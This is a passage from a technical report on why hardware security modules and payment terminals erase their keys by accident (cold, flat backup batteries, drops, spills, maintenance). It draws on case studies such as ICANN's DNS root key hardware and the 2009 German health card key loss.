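Vendors evidently expect such trips, because they document how to respond to them. One Luna alarm warns that the HSM "needs to be cooled to avoid tampering". For older models, Thales' *tamper events* describes a halt that lasts until the temperature is back within limits and somebody restarts the HSM. A valid login is then enough to resume work, unless the owner has chosen to require a separate recovery key. None of this documentation includes a count or a failure rate, so an owner cannot use it to estimate how often a shipment will cause a trip.

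The lack of reports may mean trips are rare, but some probably go unreported. An owner who restores the keys from a backup has had an outage but no leak, and may see no reason to report it. Other trips may look like ordinary hardware failures. According to IBM's security policy, administrators may notice a tamper event through an unusual start-up, such as a card that fails to initialize. If they return the card as faulty without checking the type of tamper, nobody will learn that temperature was the cause.

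Ahmadi gives the most detailed account of how accidental triggering could happen, although the account describes a hazard and not a particular incident. A fuel pump with a card reader can work through a winter in Canada or Alaska because its electronics keep the inside warm. In a power cut, that heating stops, but the battery keeps the tamper circuit running. The inside of the pump cools to the outdoor temperature, and the circuit eventually erases the keys. The pump still does not work when the power returns, and the operator typically has to send the secure module to a specialist facility to have new keys loaded.

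Ahmadi solves this with a small heater next to the memory, which switches on at −20 °C and runs on the battery during a power cut. The heater is deliberately weak, so it can hold the chip at −20 °C in ordinary winter weather, but an attacker who removes heat faster than the heater supplies it will still trigger the erasure. When the outside air is −40 °C, the heater draws an average of 7.5 milliamperes, so a fresh one-ampere-hour battery lasts between five and six days.

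The sensor's poor accuracy could defeat this arrangement. With an erase limit of −30 °C and a tolerance of ten degrees, some circuits would erase the keys at −20 °C, the temperature that the heater maintains. A limit of −40 °C, also given in the patent, would leave a margin of ten degrees. Even then, the heater drains the battery that preserves the keys, and the circuit erases them if the battery voltage falls too low.

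## Backup batteries and loss of power

An HSM's battery powers its tamper sensors and key memory while the machine is off. Without it, a thief could unplug the HSM and drill into it with no sensor running. The battery may have to last for years in a server, a delivery van or a safe, and it is one of the few parts of an HSM that is certain to wear out.

### Why a worn-out battery looks like an attack

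The sensors and the memory may fail at different voltages. Suppose a card's sensors stop working at 2.2 V, but its memory retains the key down to 1.5 V. While the battery drains from 2.2 V to 1.5 V, the key is still in memory but the sensors can't detect tampering. An attacker could drain the battery to this range, then open the case and connect a new power supply to the memory.

A designer can close this gap with a circuit that erases the key while the battery still has enough charge to do so. But the circuit measures only voltage, and a cell that has aged for ten years can give the same reading as one that an attacker drained overnight. The circuit also cannot delay erasure until someone finds the cause, because the remaining charge may run out first. Leaving out the circuit would only delay the loss, since battery-backed memory loses its contents once the voltage is low enough.

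According to Entrust, its Connect XC and nShield 5c network models need their backup batteries only when they have no mains power, and a low battery doesn't affect their performance until then. An HSM like this can work normally for months with a nearly useless battery. The next power cut then sets off the tamper response, and the owner may blame the power cut instead of the battery. If the owner bought several units at the same time, one power cut could reset them all.

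Entrust's units warn the owner with a message on the display. Entrust suggests considering a battery replacement at the next scheduled maintenance, which is reasonable if the mains power stays on until then. An owner with an unreliable supply should replace the battery sooner.

### How long a battery lasts

A simple estimate of battery life is the cell's capacity divided by the current that the circuits draw while the machine is off:

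*t* = *C* / *I*,

where *t* is the life in hours, *C* is the capacity in milliampere-hours (mAh) and *I* is the standby current in milliamperes. A CR2477 coin cell, the type that IBM fits to the 4769, holds about 950 mAh. At a standby current of 10 microamperes (0.01 mA) it lasts 95,000 hours, or about 10.8 years.

The 10 microamperes is an example, since IBM's manual gives no standby current for the 4769. The card also has two cells, probably connected in parallel, because two 3-volt cells in series would supply 6 V and the card treats a battery voltage above 4.2 V as an attack. A parallel connection would double the estimated life.

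The simple formula leaves out self-discharge, the slow loss of charge inside a cell even when nothing is connected to it. If a cell loses a fraction *s* of its remaining charge each year, its life becomes

*t* = (1 / *s*) × ln(1 + *sC* / *I*),

with *C* / *I* now expressed in years. Lithium coin cells typically lose about 1% a year at room temperature. Heat speeds up the reactions responsible, and a common rule of thumb is that reaction rates double with every 10 °C. By that rule, a cell that loses 1% a year at 20 °C would lose about 4% a year at 40 °C. The table applies both rates to a 950 mAh cell.

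| Standby current | Life without self-discharge | Life at 1% a year (about 20 °C) | Life at 4% a year (about 40 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 microamperes | 21.7 years | 19.6 years | 15.6 years |
| 10 microamperes | 10.8 years | 10.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 20 microamperes | 5.4 years | 5.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 50 microamperes | 2.2 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |

Self-discharge matters most in circuits that draw very little current, because the cell has many years to lose charge. At 50 microamperes it hardly matters. Heat can also raise the standby current, because warm transistors leak more. If a move from 20 °C to 40 °C doubled the current from 10 to 20 microamperes, battery life would drop from 10.3 years to 4.9, mostly because of the leakage. A designer who measures standby current only at 20 °C could therefore overestimate battery life by a factor of two.

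A spare HSM stored without mains power relies on its battery continuously, while an identical unit in a powered rack may hardly use its own. The spare is therefore more likely to have a flat battery when its owner needs it. Entrust guarantees at least three years of battery life for its network HSMs, including time in storage without mains power.

Voltage is also a poor measure of how much charge is left. A lithium coin cell stays close to 3 V for most of its life and then drops steeply, so a cell well past the middle of its life can give the same reading as a new one. On the 4769, the end of the battery's life is harder to judge because IBM's two documents disagree. The warning comes at 2.75 V, which leaves a margin of 0.75 V by the manual's figure of 2.0 V but only 0.35 V by the security policy's figure of 2.4 V. Manufacturers often measure a cell's capacity down to about 2 V, so a card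 that erases its secrets at 2.4 V cannot use quite all of the 950 mAh.

### Changing the batteries on an IBM 4769

The owner of a 4769 can change its batteries without returning the card to IBM, but has to keep the card powered throughout. In the IBM manual's procedure, the power comes through a USB cable. IBM doesn't sell a kit for the job, so the technician needs to get two new Renata CR2477 cells, a USB to micro-USB cable and a device that can supply power through it.

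| Step | What the technician does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shuts down the server and takes the card out of its slot | The card now depends on its old batteries, which may be almost flat |
| 2 | Connects the cable to the card and to a running device, and checks that a green light comes on | The plug is loose, or the device later goes to sleep |
| 3 | Peels the warning label off the battery holder and keeps it | A careless pull disturbs the cable |
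| 4 | Takes out the old batteries | The cable is now the only source of power, so any interruption erases the secrets |
| 5 | Inserts the new batteries one at a time | A cell goes in the wrong way round, or has gone flat on the shelf |
| 6 | Puts the label back over the batteries | The cable comes loose during handling |
| 7 | Unplugs the cable, and the green light goes out | The new batteries carry the card alone for the first time, so a mistake in step 5 now erases the secrets |
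| 8 | Puts the card back in its slot and starts the server, and the card tests itself | Static electricity damages the card during handling |

IBM warns about a loose cable, reversed batteries and static electricity, and says that other brands of battery will not work with the connector. The remaining hazards in the table follow from the order of the steps. The technician removes the card from the server before connecting the cable, which is safe if the old batteries still have some charge but risky if the owner has ignored the low-battery warning for months.

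The procedure has no step for testing the new cells. A technician could check them with a voltmeter before starting, which would take a minute and remove one cause of failure in step 7. The power source can also cut out. Many portable power banks switch themselves off when the load is very small, and a laptop may cut power to its USB ports when it goes to sleep. A plain wall adapter avoids both problems but is still vulnerable to a power cut.

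The manual's list of hardware requirements reserves the micro-USB connector for development and states that customers should not use it, but the battery instructions tell customers to use it. One warning also refers to backing up the power "with a fresh battery", then immediately requires the USB cable. The detailed procedure is probably the one to follow, but a careful owner might ask IBM first, because a mistake would ruin the card.

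### When a fan carries the batteries

On Entrust's Connect XC and nShield 5c, the backup batteries sit on the same removable tray as the fans, so a technician who changes a fan also removes the battery power that protects the unit when it has no mains supply.

Entrust allows technicians to change the tray with the mains connected and recommends putting the unit into standby with the button on the front. In standby, the tamper circuits keep running on mains power, so the technician has no time limit. If someone disconnects the mains, a new tray has to be in place within one hour. Otherwise the unit registers a tamper event and returns to its factory state, and the owner has to restore the keys.

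Technicians can easily break the one-hour limit while trying to work safely. Many unplug equipment before working on it, which is the safer habit with most equipment, but here it starts the countdown. If the replacement tray is the wrong part, an hour may not be enough to find another. A power cut during a change in standby would presumably start the same countdown, because the unit would have lost both sources of power.

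Entrust's newer nShield 5c 10G has a separate battery module and four fans that a technician can replace one by one. It keeps running with two working fans, and Entrust expects it not to overheat in a server room within the permitted temperature range. A technician who pulls out the wrong fan has time to put it back. Separating the fans from the batteries keeps fan replacement, a common repair, from causing a security event without making the tamper circuit less sensitive.

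### The batteries behind the DNS root key

The best-documented case of an owner planning around HSM batteries is ICANN's management of the root key of the domain name system. In 2010 ICANN began using four HSMs for the key, two at a facility on the US East Coast and two at another on the West Coast. If one HSM or site failed, the others could take over.

*Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (ICANN, 2015) explains why ICANN decided to replace all four hardware security modules (HSMs) after five years. The batteries had an expected life of ten years from manufacture, while the manufacturer's warranty covered them for five years from first use. A unit that spent six years on a shelf could therefore pass its expected battery life while still under warranty. All four HSMs reported their batteries as good, but ICANN recognized that the batteries might all fail at around the same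 time because the units had similar production dates.

Suppose each of the four batteries has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a fault shared by the whole production run makes them all fail that year. That chance is 1,600 times as large, and buying a fifth or sixth HSM from the same run would barely reduce it. These probabilities are invented, but the shared fault would be the larger risk with almost any plausible figures.

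ICANN therefore arranged for the four replacements to have different manufacture dates and batteries from different production runs. It tested them before use and planned to run them alongside the old units for a while. At least three trusted community representatives, the outside volunteers who hold the credentials for the key, had to take part in moving it. Fitting the old HSMs with new batteries would have required returning them to the manufacturer, and ICANN did not want the key material to leave its secure facilities.

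The danger was more an interruption of service than permanent loss of the key, because ICANN had further backups it could activate under its disaster recovery plan. Without them, four batteries of the same age would have been a much more serious risk.

The next replacement was harder because ICANN had to change vendors. In April 2023 it learned that the manufacturer was ending production of the Keyper HSMs without a successor. The 2015 units could import the key from the older models because both came from the same vendor, but a Keyper cannot export its key to another vendor's HSM. Changing the hardware now required a rollover, which means changing the root key.

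The announcement came just after the team had begun a rollover on the old hardware. According to *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root* from IANA (the set of functions, run by ICANN, that includes managing the root zone), the team generated a new key in a Keyper that same month, then concluded that it would probably abandon the key for one made on a new platform. The team kept the 2023 key as a fallback and bought spare Keypers.

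In 2024, ICANN chose a Level 3 module, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, as its new platform. It had originally looked for a Level 4 replacement. Its remark that reliance on long-life batteries "can be a single point of failure" helped to justify accepting Level 3, but no battery failure forced the decision. ICANN chose the Luna over the other finalist, made by Utimaco, because the Luna had a built-in display and a dedicated backup HSM.

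A battery is a single point of failure for each HSM more than for the key. With four HSMs and separate backups, one dead battery would not interrupt service. Batteries become a single point of failure for the whole system only if they share a defect or an expiry date, a problem ICANN had dealt with in 2015.

A Level 3 HSM may still depend on a battery, since some Luna HSMs also lose their contents when a battery runs down. The Luna USB HSM 7 can be backed up only to another Luna HSM, whereas the Keyper system kept encrypted backups on smart cards. If a backup HSM also depends on a battery, its owner should check that battery's age separately.

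The rollover was still in preparation in spring 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) covers a ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April. Staff prepared the signatures for the third quarter and destroyed two of the facility's HSMs, 5E and 6E. The signing logs include one set for staying in the current phase of the rollover and two for backing out to an earlier phase if the new key caused trouble.

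The 2024 plan was to switch to the new key on 11 October 2026, two and a half years after it was created. The old key would be revoked in the first quarter of 2027, and the old key and the remaining Keypers destroyed in the second and third quarters. The April records predate the switch, so they don't show whether it happened on schedule. But the timetable gives a sense of how long it takes to replace a key that the whole internet relies on, even when the old one is intact and the work is planned years ahead.

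### The German health card key

In July 2009, during Germany's test of an electronic health card, an HSM erased the root key, which was used to authenticate every other key in the system. No backup existed. The company gematik ran the project, and D-TRUST operated the trust center that issued the cards' certificates.

The German security consultancy Secorvo (2009) reported in its newsletter that the HSM had registered problems in its power supply as an attack and erased all its keys. D-TRUST had to create a new root certificate, and several hundred sample cards needed replacing. The headline of Gematik's announcement translates as "Security mechanisms for root certificates effective," which accurately described the HSM's response.

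The news reached English-speaking readers through a cryptography mailing list, where Gutmann (2009), in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, cited a report by the German news site heise and described the cause only as a failed HSM. Secorvo's account is more specific and supports calling the event an accidental trigger. It does not establish whether the voltage dropped, rose or disappeared completely, or whether a backup battery was involved, so the common description of the event as a voltage drop is unconfirmed.

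The difference matters for preventing a repeat. On an IBM 4769, for example, a drop in supply voltage only resets the card, while a large enough surge or a flat battery erases its secrets. An uninterruptible power supply would help against a power cut and perhaps a surge, but not against a worn-out battery on the card. Secorvo does not name the HSM, so its limits are unknown.

The damage was small because the project was still at the test stage. Kelm (2009), replying in the same mailing-list thread, wrote that those responsible kept stressing that the loss affected only a few hundred test cards, but he still considered it a stupid mistake. Secorvo suggested two better ways to run such a test. The operators could have kept a root key for fictitious data in ordinary software, or copied the planned production system in full, including the backup and restoration of the key. Instead, they used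 a production-grade erase circuit with no way to recover the key.

The loss would have been much worse if real cards had been in circulation. In a follow-up message, Gutmann explained that the health card system was more like a cash machine network, which relies on master keys, than a conventional public-key infrastructure, in which authorities issue and revoke certificates. The cards' "certificates" were compact bundles of data that depended on the master key, and the system had no revocation lists. He concluded that losing the master key would be "game over" for such a system.

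Gutmann thought that replacing the root key of a conventional PKI was also extremely disruptive. He mentioned a trial in which the only way to do it was to rebuild the whole system, and gave this as the reason that root certificates have lifetimes of 20 to 40 years. The DNS root is a partial counterexample, since ICANN had completed one rollover before planning the second. If an HSM's battery lasts ten years, a root key with a 20-year life has to survive at least one change of battery or hardware, and a key with a 40-year life at least three. The key could be lost during any of these changes.

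### Spare copies and other losses

A second copy of the key would have made the German loss only an inconvenience. Schiller (2009), then the network manager at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in the same thread how his group had protected the root key for a PKI serving US universities. They generated the key outside any HSM and loaded it into two HSMs. They then split it into five shares, any three of which could reconstruct it, and gave five people a CD with one share each. Because a share is tiny, each CD held thousands of copies of it, along with the source code of the program that combines the shares.

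This arrangement tolerates the loss of any two discs. If each disc has a 10% chance of being unreadable, and the discs fail independently, the chance that fewer than three are readable is about 0.9%, compared with a 10% chance of failure for a single disc. The thousands of copies on each disc help if it is scratched, but not if it is burned or lost. Discs from the same batch can also deteriorate together, as batteries can.

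The drawback is that the key once existed outside an HSM, where a compromised computer could have copied it. Any three of the disc holders could also work together to reconstruct it without an HSM. Schiller accepted these risks partly because an earlier experience with a large HSM had persuaded him that an owner whose only copy of a key is inside an HSM depends entirely on the vendor. ICANN's forced rollover supports his point, since ICANN was well funded and had several working HSMs but still could not move its key to another brand.

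He also admitted that his group was supposed to check the discs every few years and that it was "probably time to do that now." If nobody tests a backup or measures a battery, the owner may discover a problem only during an emergency.

Secorvo also mentions that a worldwide banking PKI lost its root keys "in the same way" almost ten years before the German case, shortly after it began operating. The newsletter does not name the system or give technical details, so this is weak evidence about the cause, but it suggests that the German event was not unique.

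Too few such losses are publicly documented to estimate how often they happen. Gutmann thought that the health card was the first case outside a private system in which a root key's role as a single point of failure had caused real trouble, and he believed that similar failures were much more common in private systems. He gave no figures, and he was discussing the loss of root keys in general. None of these accounts describes an HSM losing its only copy of a key simply because its battery ran flat, although the mechanism is well documented and both IBM and Entrust warn about it.

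### When an HSM can do without active protection

An owner can avoid many of these problems by choosing an HSM without active tamper response, and the German health system later allowed such modules for another purpose. *Germany Is Rolling Out Nation-Scale Key Escrow* (Götte, 2025) examines the specification for the country's electronic patient records. The system derives the keys to millions of people's records from a central secret inside an HSM. The specification requires only Level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard, which a module can satisfy with a hard, opaque coating and no active tamper detection. This is a minimum, so operators may have installed something stronger.

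Götte considers this inadequate because a foreign intelligence service that obtained one of the HSMs could extract the central secret in a laboratory and decrypt any records it had already captured. He says the required level of protection is considerably lower than that of an average card payment terminal.

His objection applies less to ICANN's choice of Level 3, because the DNS root key signs data rather than unlocking it. If intruders reached the HSMs, ICANN could announce the breach and replace the key, and signatures made with the stolen key would be useless once computers stopped trusting it. A stolen key that unlocks medical records does lasting damage, because nobody can make those records private again. Active erasure therefore matters more for the health records than for the DNS root.

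Accidental erasure would also be more damaging there. According to Götte, the operators must keep old central secrets indefinitely because older records remain encrypted under them. If a flat battery erased the only copy of a secret, the records that depend on it could become unreadable. An HSM with active tamper response would protect the secrets better from theft, but only an owner with a tested backup could safely use one.

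## Drops, vibration and spilled liquid in payment terminals

Payment terminals rarely need a backup of their keys, because the company that processes a shop's card payments can load new keys into a replacement. Designers can therefore make the tamper sensors very sensitive. However, terminals get much rougher treatment than HSMs. Waiters drop them, customers lean on them, and people spill drinks on them.

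A terminal protects customers' PINs and the keys that encrypt them. Some attackers want the keys, while others want to hide a bug, a small circuit that records button presses, inside the case and put the terminal back on the counter. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council's *PCI PTS POI Evaluation FAQs* (2020) tells test laboratories to assume that a standard bug measures 15 × 15 × 5 mm and has its own wireless link. A gap of a few millimeters is therefore enough for an attack, so the sensors have to react to very small movements of the case.

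### How a terminal detects opening

Many terminals rely on pressed contacts. The closed case pushes a small metal dome or conductive pad against two contacts on the circuit board, completing a circuit. Opening the case releases the dome or pad and breaks the circuit. Hackaday's *Name these parts* (2011) describes a handheld Verifone Vx570 that a hobbyist took apart. A switch pressed against the underside of the display disabled the terminal once he removed the parts above it. The article's writer guessed that a lithium battery inside powered the circuit that disabled the terminal.

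If switches are the main protection around a physical keypad, the 2020 FAQs require at least three hidden switches that an attacker would have to defeat separately. The switches also need protection against glue and conductive liquids, which attackers inject to hold a switch closed while they open the case. One defense is a guard ring, an extra conductor around the contact. Liquid that reaches the contact also touches the ring, and the circuit registers the connection as an attack.

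A tamper mesh covers the areas between the switches. *Tamper detection system* (Wade and Hafemann, 2018), a patent belonging to the payments company Square, describes a mesh of two interwoven conductors. One detects a break, such as one caused by a drill, and the other detects a short circuit.

All of this has to work while the terminal is off, usually on a coin battery. *Anti-tamper circuit with internal local oscillator* (Rezayee, Shivnaraine and colleagues, 2017), another Square patent, describes a circuit that saves power by checking the sensors at intervals. A slow clock runs continuously and, in each cycle, briefly switches on an oscillator at least ten times as fast. This oscillator drives the signals that test the temperature sensor, switches and mesh.

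### How an accident produces the same signal

The tamper circuit measures only whether current flows where it should. Several kinds of accident change that in the same way as an attack.

| Accident | What happens inside the terminal | Signal | Attack with the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | The case stops but the parts inside keep moving, and a pressed contact separates | Open circuit, often for a few milliseconds | Opening the case |
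| Pressure on the case | The plastic bends away from a contact, or a mesh conductor cracks | Open circuit, brief or permanent | Prying the seam apart; drilling |
| Loose screw | The case presses less firmly on a contact | Open circuit that comes and goes | Removing the cover |
| Conductive liquid | Current flows between conductors that should be separate | Short circuit | Injecting conductive liquid around a switch |

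A rough calculation shows why drops trigger tamper sensors so easily. If a terminal falls from a height *h* and stops within a distance *d*, its average deceleration is *h* / *d* times the acceleration of gravity. A fall of one meter that ends within one millimeter gives 1,000 times gravity. Holding a one-gram part in place during that impact takes about 10 newtons. If the case presses on the part with only 5 newtons, the contact separates when the terminal lands in a direction that works against that pressure.

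With the same figures, a fall of about half a meter would be enough to trigger the sensor. A loose screw that halved the pressure would also halve that height, so a terminal that has survived many drops can fail after a small one. These numbers are illustrative, and real casings absorb part of the shock by bending.

A contact that separates in a drop usually bounces back within milliseconds. If the circuit checks its switches only at intervals, the bounce may fall between two checks and have no effect. Wade and Hafemann suggest adding capacitors, which store charge and so slow down the change in voltage. Suppose a closed contact keeps a capacitor at 3 V, and the alarm trips at 1.5 V. After the contact opens, the voltage falls as

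*V* = 3 × exp(−*t* / *RC*),

where *t* is the time, *R* is the resistance through which the capacitor discharges and *C* is its capacitance. With *R* = 1 megohm and *C* = 10 nanofarads, the voltage takes about 7 milliseconds to reach 1.5 V. A bounce of 2 milliseconds leaves it at about 2.5 V, and no alarm follows.

This kind of filter weakens security only slightly, because somebody who pries a case apart holds the contacts open for far longer than 7 milliseconds. It does not prevent false alarms when the cause persists, such as a cracked shell or liquid on the circuit board.

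For liquids, the result depends on how well the liquid conducts and where the designer sets the threshold. In one of the circuits that Wade and Hafemann describe, a battery feeds a mesh conductor through a resistor. If liquid connects the conductor to ground, the voltage on it becomes

*V* = *V*₀ × *L* / (*R* + *L*),

where *V*₀ is the battery voltage, *R* is the resistor and *L* is the resistance of the liquid. With a 3 V battery and a resistor of 1 megohm, a threshold of 1.5 V trips when *L* falls to 1 megohm, which a film of dirty moisture might manage. The patent gives 0.01 V as an example of a threshold. At that setting *L* has to fall to about 3,300 ohms, so the circuit would ignore slight dampness but could still trip if someone spilled a salty or sugary drink.

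The detector in this circuit registers a short as a collapse of the battery supply, so a spilled drink, an attack and a dead battery can all give the same reading.

The patent also mentions events that are too subtle to trip a conventional detector immediately but later develop into a false alarm. A hairline crack that widens as the terminal warms up would fit this description, as would corrosion after a spill. A merchant might then find the terminal locked on a day when nobody had dropped it or spilled anything on it.

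### What the PIN device standard requires

The standard for these devices is PCI PTS POI (PIN Transaction Security, Point of Interaction), currently at version 7.0. Malone (2025), in *Just Published*, counts 59 changed requirements since version 6.2. One change allows a terminal to leave keys unerased after a tamper event if it uses forward secrecy, so that a stolen key does not reveal earlier messages, and if nobody can extract the key without destroying the processor that uses it. This might let future terminals keep some of their keys after a drop, but a terminal that keeps its keys can still be locked.

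Version 6 will matter for years because the PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025) let makers obtain new approvals under it until 30 June 2026 and moved the expiry of those approvals to April 2032.

Version 6.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) requires a terminal that detects physical penetration to become "immediately inoperable" and automatically erase its sensitive data. The rule covers drilling, lasers, solvents, opened covers, split seams and access through ventilation openings. It has no exception for accidents. The 2020 FAQs confirm that a device without an active tamper response cannot pass, even if it never handles a PIN.

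The rule on environmental conditions is looser. Changes in temperature, voltage or other conditions must not compromise the terminal's security, but the terminal does not have to erase anything when it gets too hot or too cold. A maker can meet the rule with a design that stays secure outside its normal range, or with one that shuts down or erases its keys. The physical requirements also don't set a drop height that a terminal must survive or a limit on false alarms. The maker must publish a security policy, such as Verifone's *E280 Series* (2020), that includes the model's environmental requirements, so buyers can look them up.

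Terminals must also test themselves at start-up and at least once a day, and fail securely if the test finds a problem. A component damaged in the afternoon could therefore lock a terminal the next morning.

The PCI Security Standards Council restricts protective cases, such as rubber bumpers, because they can hide signs of tampering. The 2020 FAQs, written for version 5, allow only transparent cases that leave the card readers uncovered. These limits make false alarms from drops a little harder to prevent.

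After a tamper event, the terminal must stop taking PIN payments. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PTS POI Evaluation FAQs* (2022) allow at most one reset before the device must be sent away for inspection and repair. For that reset, someone on site must confirm that no tampering took place, two people must share control, and a log must record who did what and when. If these conditions are not met, the terminal needs inspection, new keys and recommissioning, and its design must enforce this rather than rely on the owner's procedures.

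### What terminal suppliers tell merchants

Suppliers' help pages list the causes one would expect from the circuits. Stripe's *What happens if my Terminal card reader is tampered with?* lists shaking, drops, liquids and attempts at unauthorized access. The reader then locks permanently, and the merchant must replace it. Bank of America's *SP30 PIN Pad* (2025) lists a fall from an "extreme height," a cracked shell, the removal of any screw, and extreme heat or cold, but gives no specific heights or temperatures. Paynt's *PAX terminal errors* adds power surges.

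Shaking a reader by hand might produce an acceleration of ten times gravity, far less than the hundreds of times gravity in a hard landing. That should trip only a reader whose contacts are already loose. Stripe's warning against shaking may simply be advice to handle the readers gently.

*What Does It Mean When an EFTPOS Terminal Has "Tampered"?* (2026), from the New Zealand supplier EFTPOS Central, says a tamper message does not usually mean an attempted break-in. It lists physical shock among the most common causes and notes that the casing may still look normal. Pressure on the case, harsh environments and failed components can also trigger the message. Adyen's *Tampered* treats the same message as a security breach and tells merchants to stop using the terminal immediately. Both can be right, because even if most messages come from accidents, a company that cannot see inside the terminal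 cannot safely assume that a particular one did.

In most cases the merchant has to return or replace the device. According to MyTime's *Ingenico*, repairing a locked Ingenico terminal typically takes four to six weeks, during which the merchant can borrow another one for $99 or type in card details by hand. According to *Troubleshooting the Terminal*, PayPal offers a replacement if the terminal is still under warranty.

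Some makers can bring a locked terminal back into service. According to WizarPOS's *Learning Tampered Events*, the terminal deletes all its payment keys after a drop or an attempt to open it. The merchant inserts a memory card and restarts the terminal, which writes a file to the card. The merchant then sends this file to WizarPOS with an explanation of what happened. If the company approves, it returns a file that reactivates the terminal once.

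WizarPOS's *Recover a Tampered Terminal* lists three reasons a merchant can select: the terminal arrived in a tampered state, somebody triggered it during a repair, or it fell. WizarPOS has probably seen or expected such cases, and the first option suggests that some terminals trip in transit. The instructions don't include the on-site check by two people that the council's FAQs describe, though WizarPOS may arrange that separately. Either way, someone has to load new payment keys before the terminal can take payments again.

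Bank of America's PIN pad displays a password prompt, so authorized staff may be able to clear that lockout too. The bank still tells merchants to swap the device. Replacing a cheap PIN pad probably costs less than sending two people to inspect it.

### Flat batteries, cash machines and fuel pumps

A terminal can lock itself without any rough handling. PAX's *Why does my terminal say Attacked, Triggered, or PED Tampered?* explains that these messages can appear after a drop, but also when the internal battery is damaged or needs replacing. In every case, PAX asks owners to send the terminal in for repair. Spare terminals are most at risk, as with HSMs, but a shop could switch them on every few months to find the problem early.

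Ordinary maintenance can also trigger the tamper switches in cash machine keypads. Triton warns technicians that its T10 keypad contains switches that deactivate it if anyone removes it from the machine, and that it then needs reactivation. Triton lists these switches as a difference from its older T5 keypad, so a technician used to the T5 could disable a T10 by taking it out to reach something behind it. The council dropped its requirement for removal detection in version 6 of the terminal standard and made such detection optional for devices approved under versions 4 and 5, so designers of payment terminals can now avoid this accidental trigger.

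Payment terminals in fuel pumps are exposed to the weather all year. Australia's Department of Industry approves the FLEXPAY terminal in Gilbarco pumps for outdoor use between −10 °C and 55 °C. This is an operating range, not a tamper limit, so a colder night would not necessarily erase the terminal's keys. The Maxim patent gives the clearest account of how cold could erase them, describing a pump that loses its heating in a power cut.

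### Missing failure rates

Public sources list many causes of accidental lockouts but not how often they occur. No terminal maker, payment company or standards body appears to publish the rate of tamper lockouts or the share that turned out to be accidental. Recalls and security bulletins about accidental lockouts are also hard to find. EFTPOS Central says many tamper events are accidental, and its statement deserves some weight because the company deals with such terminals, but it gives no count.

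Verifone's *Device-Related Services* contract requires the company and its customer to discuss ways to reduce returns if repairs under an extended repair plan reach 5% of the covered devices returned in a quarter. This threshold is not a failure rate, because it counts repairs of many kinds and compares them with returned devices instead of all the devices in use.

Manufacturers probably have better data than they publish. Gilbarco's *MDE-5127 Warranty Return EMV Part Checklist* (2013) is a form for technicians returning a card reader or keypad from a fuel pump. They record the symptom, any physical damage, and notes such as site conditions or weather. A few thousand of these forms could show whether lockouts are more common in cold weeks or after visible damage. The causes would still be partly guesswork, because a merchant who hopes for a free replacement has a reason not to mention that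 the device was dropped.

### Square's patent on false alarms

Square's 2018 patent describes a method meant to distinguish accidents from attacks by learning how each card reader behaves in its surroundings. The reader records the voltage on its mesh conductors over time, along with temperature, humidity and pressure. It may also use an accelerometer, a gyroscope or its location. Some conductors are used to detect attacks while others collect this data, or the same conductor does both at different times.

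Software then looks for voltage changes that coincide with changes in the environment. If the voltage on one conductor sags every humid afternoon and recovers overnight, the reader, or a server that receives its data, can attribute the pattern to moisture and store it in a profile for that reader. The server can also compare readers by location and type of business. Wade and Hafemann's examples are humid or hot places like Florida and Arizona, and a merchant who is always on the move and often drops the reader.

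The profile can change the alarm mainly by setting a new threshold or by switching off a conductor that causes repeated false alarms. In the earlier example with a 3 V battery and a 1-megohm resistor, lowering the threshold from 1.5 V to 1 V would let the reader tolerate moisture with a resistance as low as 500,000 ohms, instead of 1 megohm. A server could also apply the profile to similar readers nearby before they have any false alarms.

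An attacker could train the reader by keeping it in a steamy room for a few weeks, which might lower its threshold, and then attack it with conductive liquid. If the profile had switched off a conductor, the attacker could look for a way in through the area that conductor used to protect. Sharing profiles between readers might spread the weakness. To address part of this problem, the patent proposes using the conductors near the seams for detection, where attackers are more likely to go, and watching a suspicious conductor for longer in case the signal comes from a more sophisticated attack. A designer could also limit how far any profile can move the threshold.

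A patent does not have to show that anyone has built the invention, and this one includes no test results or counts of false alarms before and after the method was applied. Square may use all, some or none of the method. The capacitors seem safer because they filter out short bounces and an attacker cannot train them.

### What carries over to larger hardware

Pressed contacts work the same way in a large enclosure as in a card reader, but a large enclosure may need many more of them, and a shock can separate any one. If each contact independently has a 0.1% chance of opening during a particular shock, the chance of a false alarm is 0.3% with three contacts and about 18% with 200. Filtering therefore matters more as the enclosure grows, especially for equipment that has to survive shipping.

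A conductive liquid leaking from a cooling hose can bridge two mesh conductors and lower the resistance between them, just as spilled coffee can in a payment terminal. Longer conductors give a leak more places to connect them.

Falls from counter height, squeezed cases and spilled drinks are hazards of hand-held use, so they are poor guides to how often tamper sensors would trip in a large machine such as a server rack. The contacts in such a machine would instead face years of weak vibration from fans and pumps. This vibration is unlikely to open a sound contact, but it could loosen screws or wear the contact surfaces.

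Other equipment can also cost more to replace than a payment terminal, which affects how sensitive its sensors should be. A device should respond when the chance of an attack exceeds *A* / *S*, the replacement cost divided by the possible loss. A terminal that costs $300 to replace and protects against a $300,000 fraud should therefore lock itself at a 0.1% chance of attack. If the equipment costs $30,000 and the possible loss stays the same, the threshold rises to 10%. A more valuable secret would lower the threshold.

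## Enclosures that measure their own surface or motion

Switches and ordinary tamper meshes mostly detect only whether current flows. Some researchers have built enclosures that measure a continuous quantity, such as capacitance, and compare each reading with a reference taken when the device was intact. This can reveal subtle attacks, such as inserting a needle less than a millimeter thick into a computer case. But the reading also changes when the enclosure warms up, ages or vibrates, so the designer has to decide how much change to tolerate.

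In simplified form,

*reading* = *reference* + *drift* + *noise* + *effect of an attack*.

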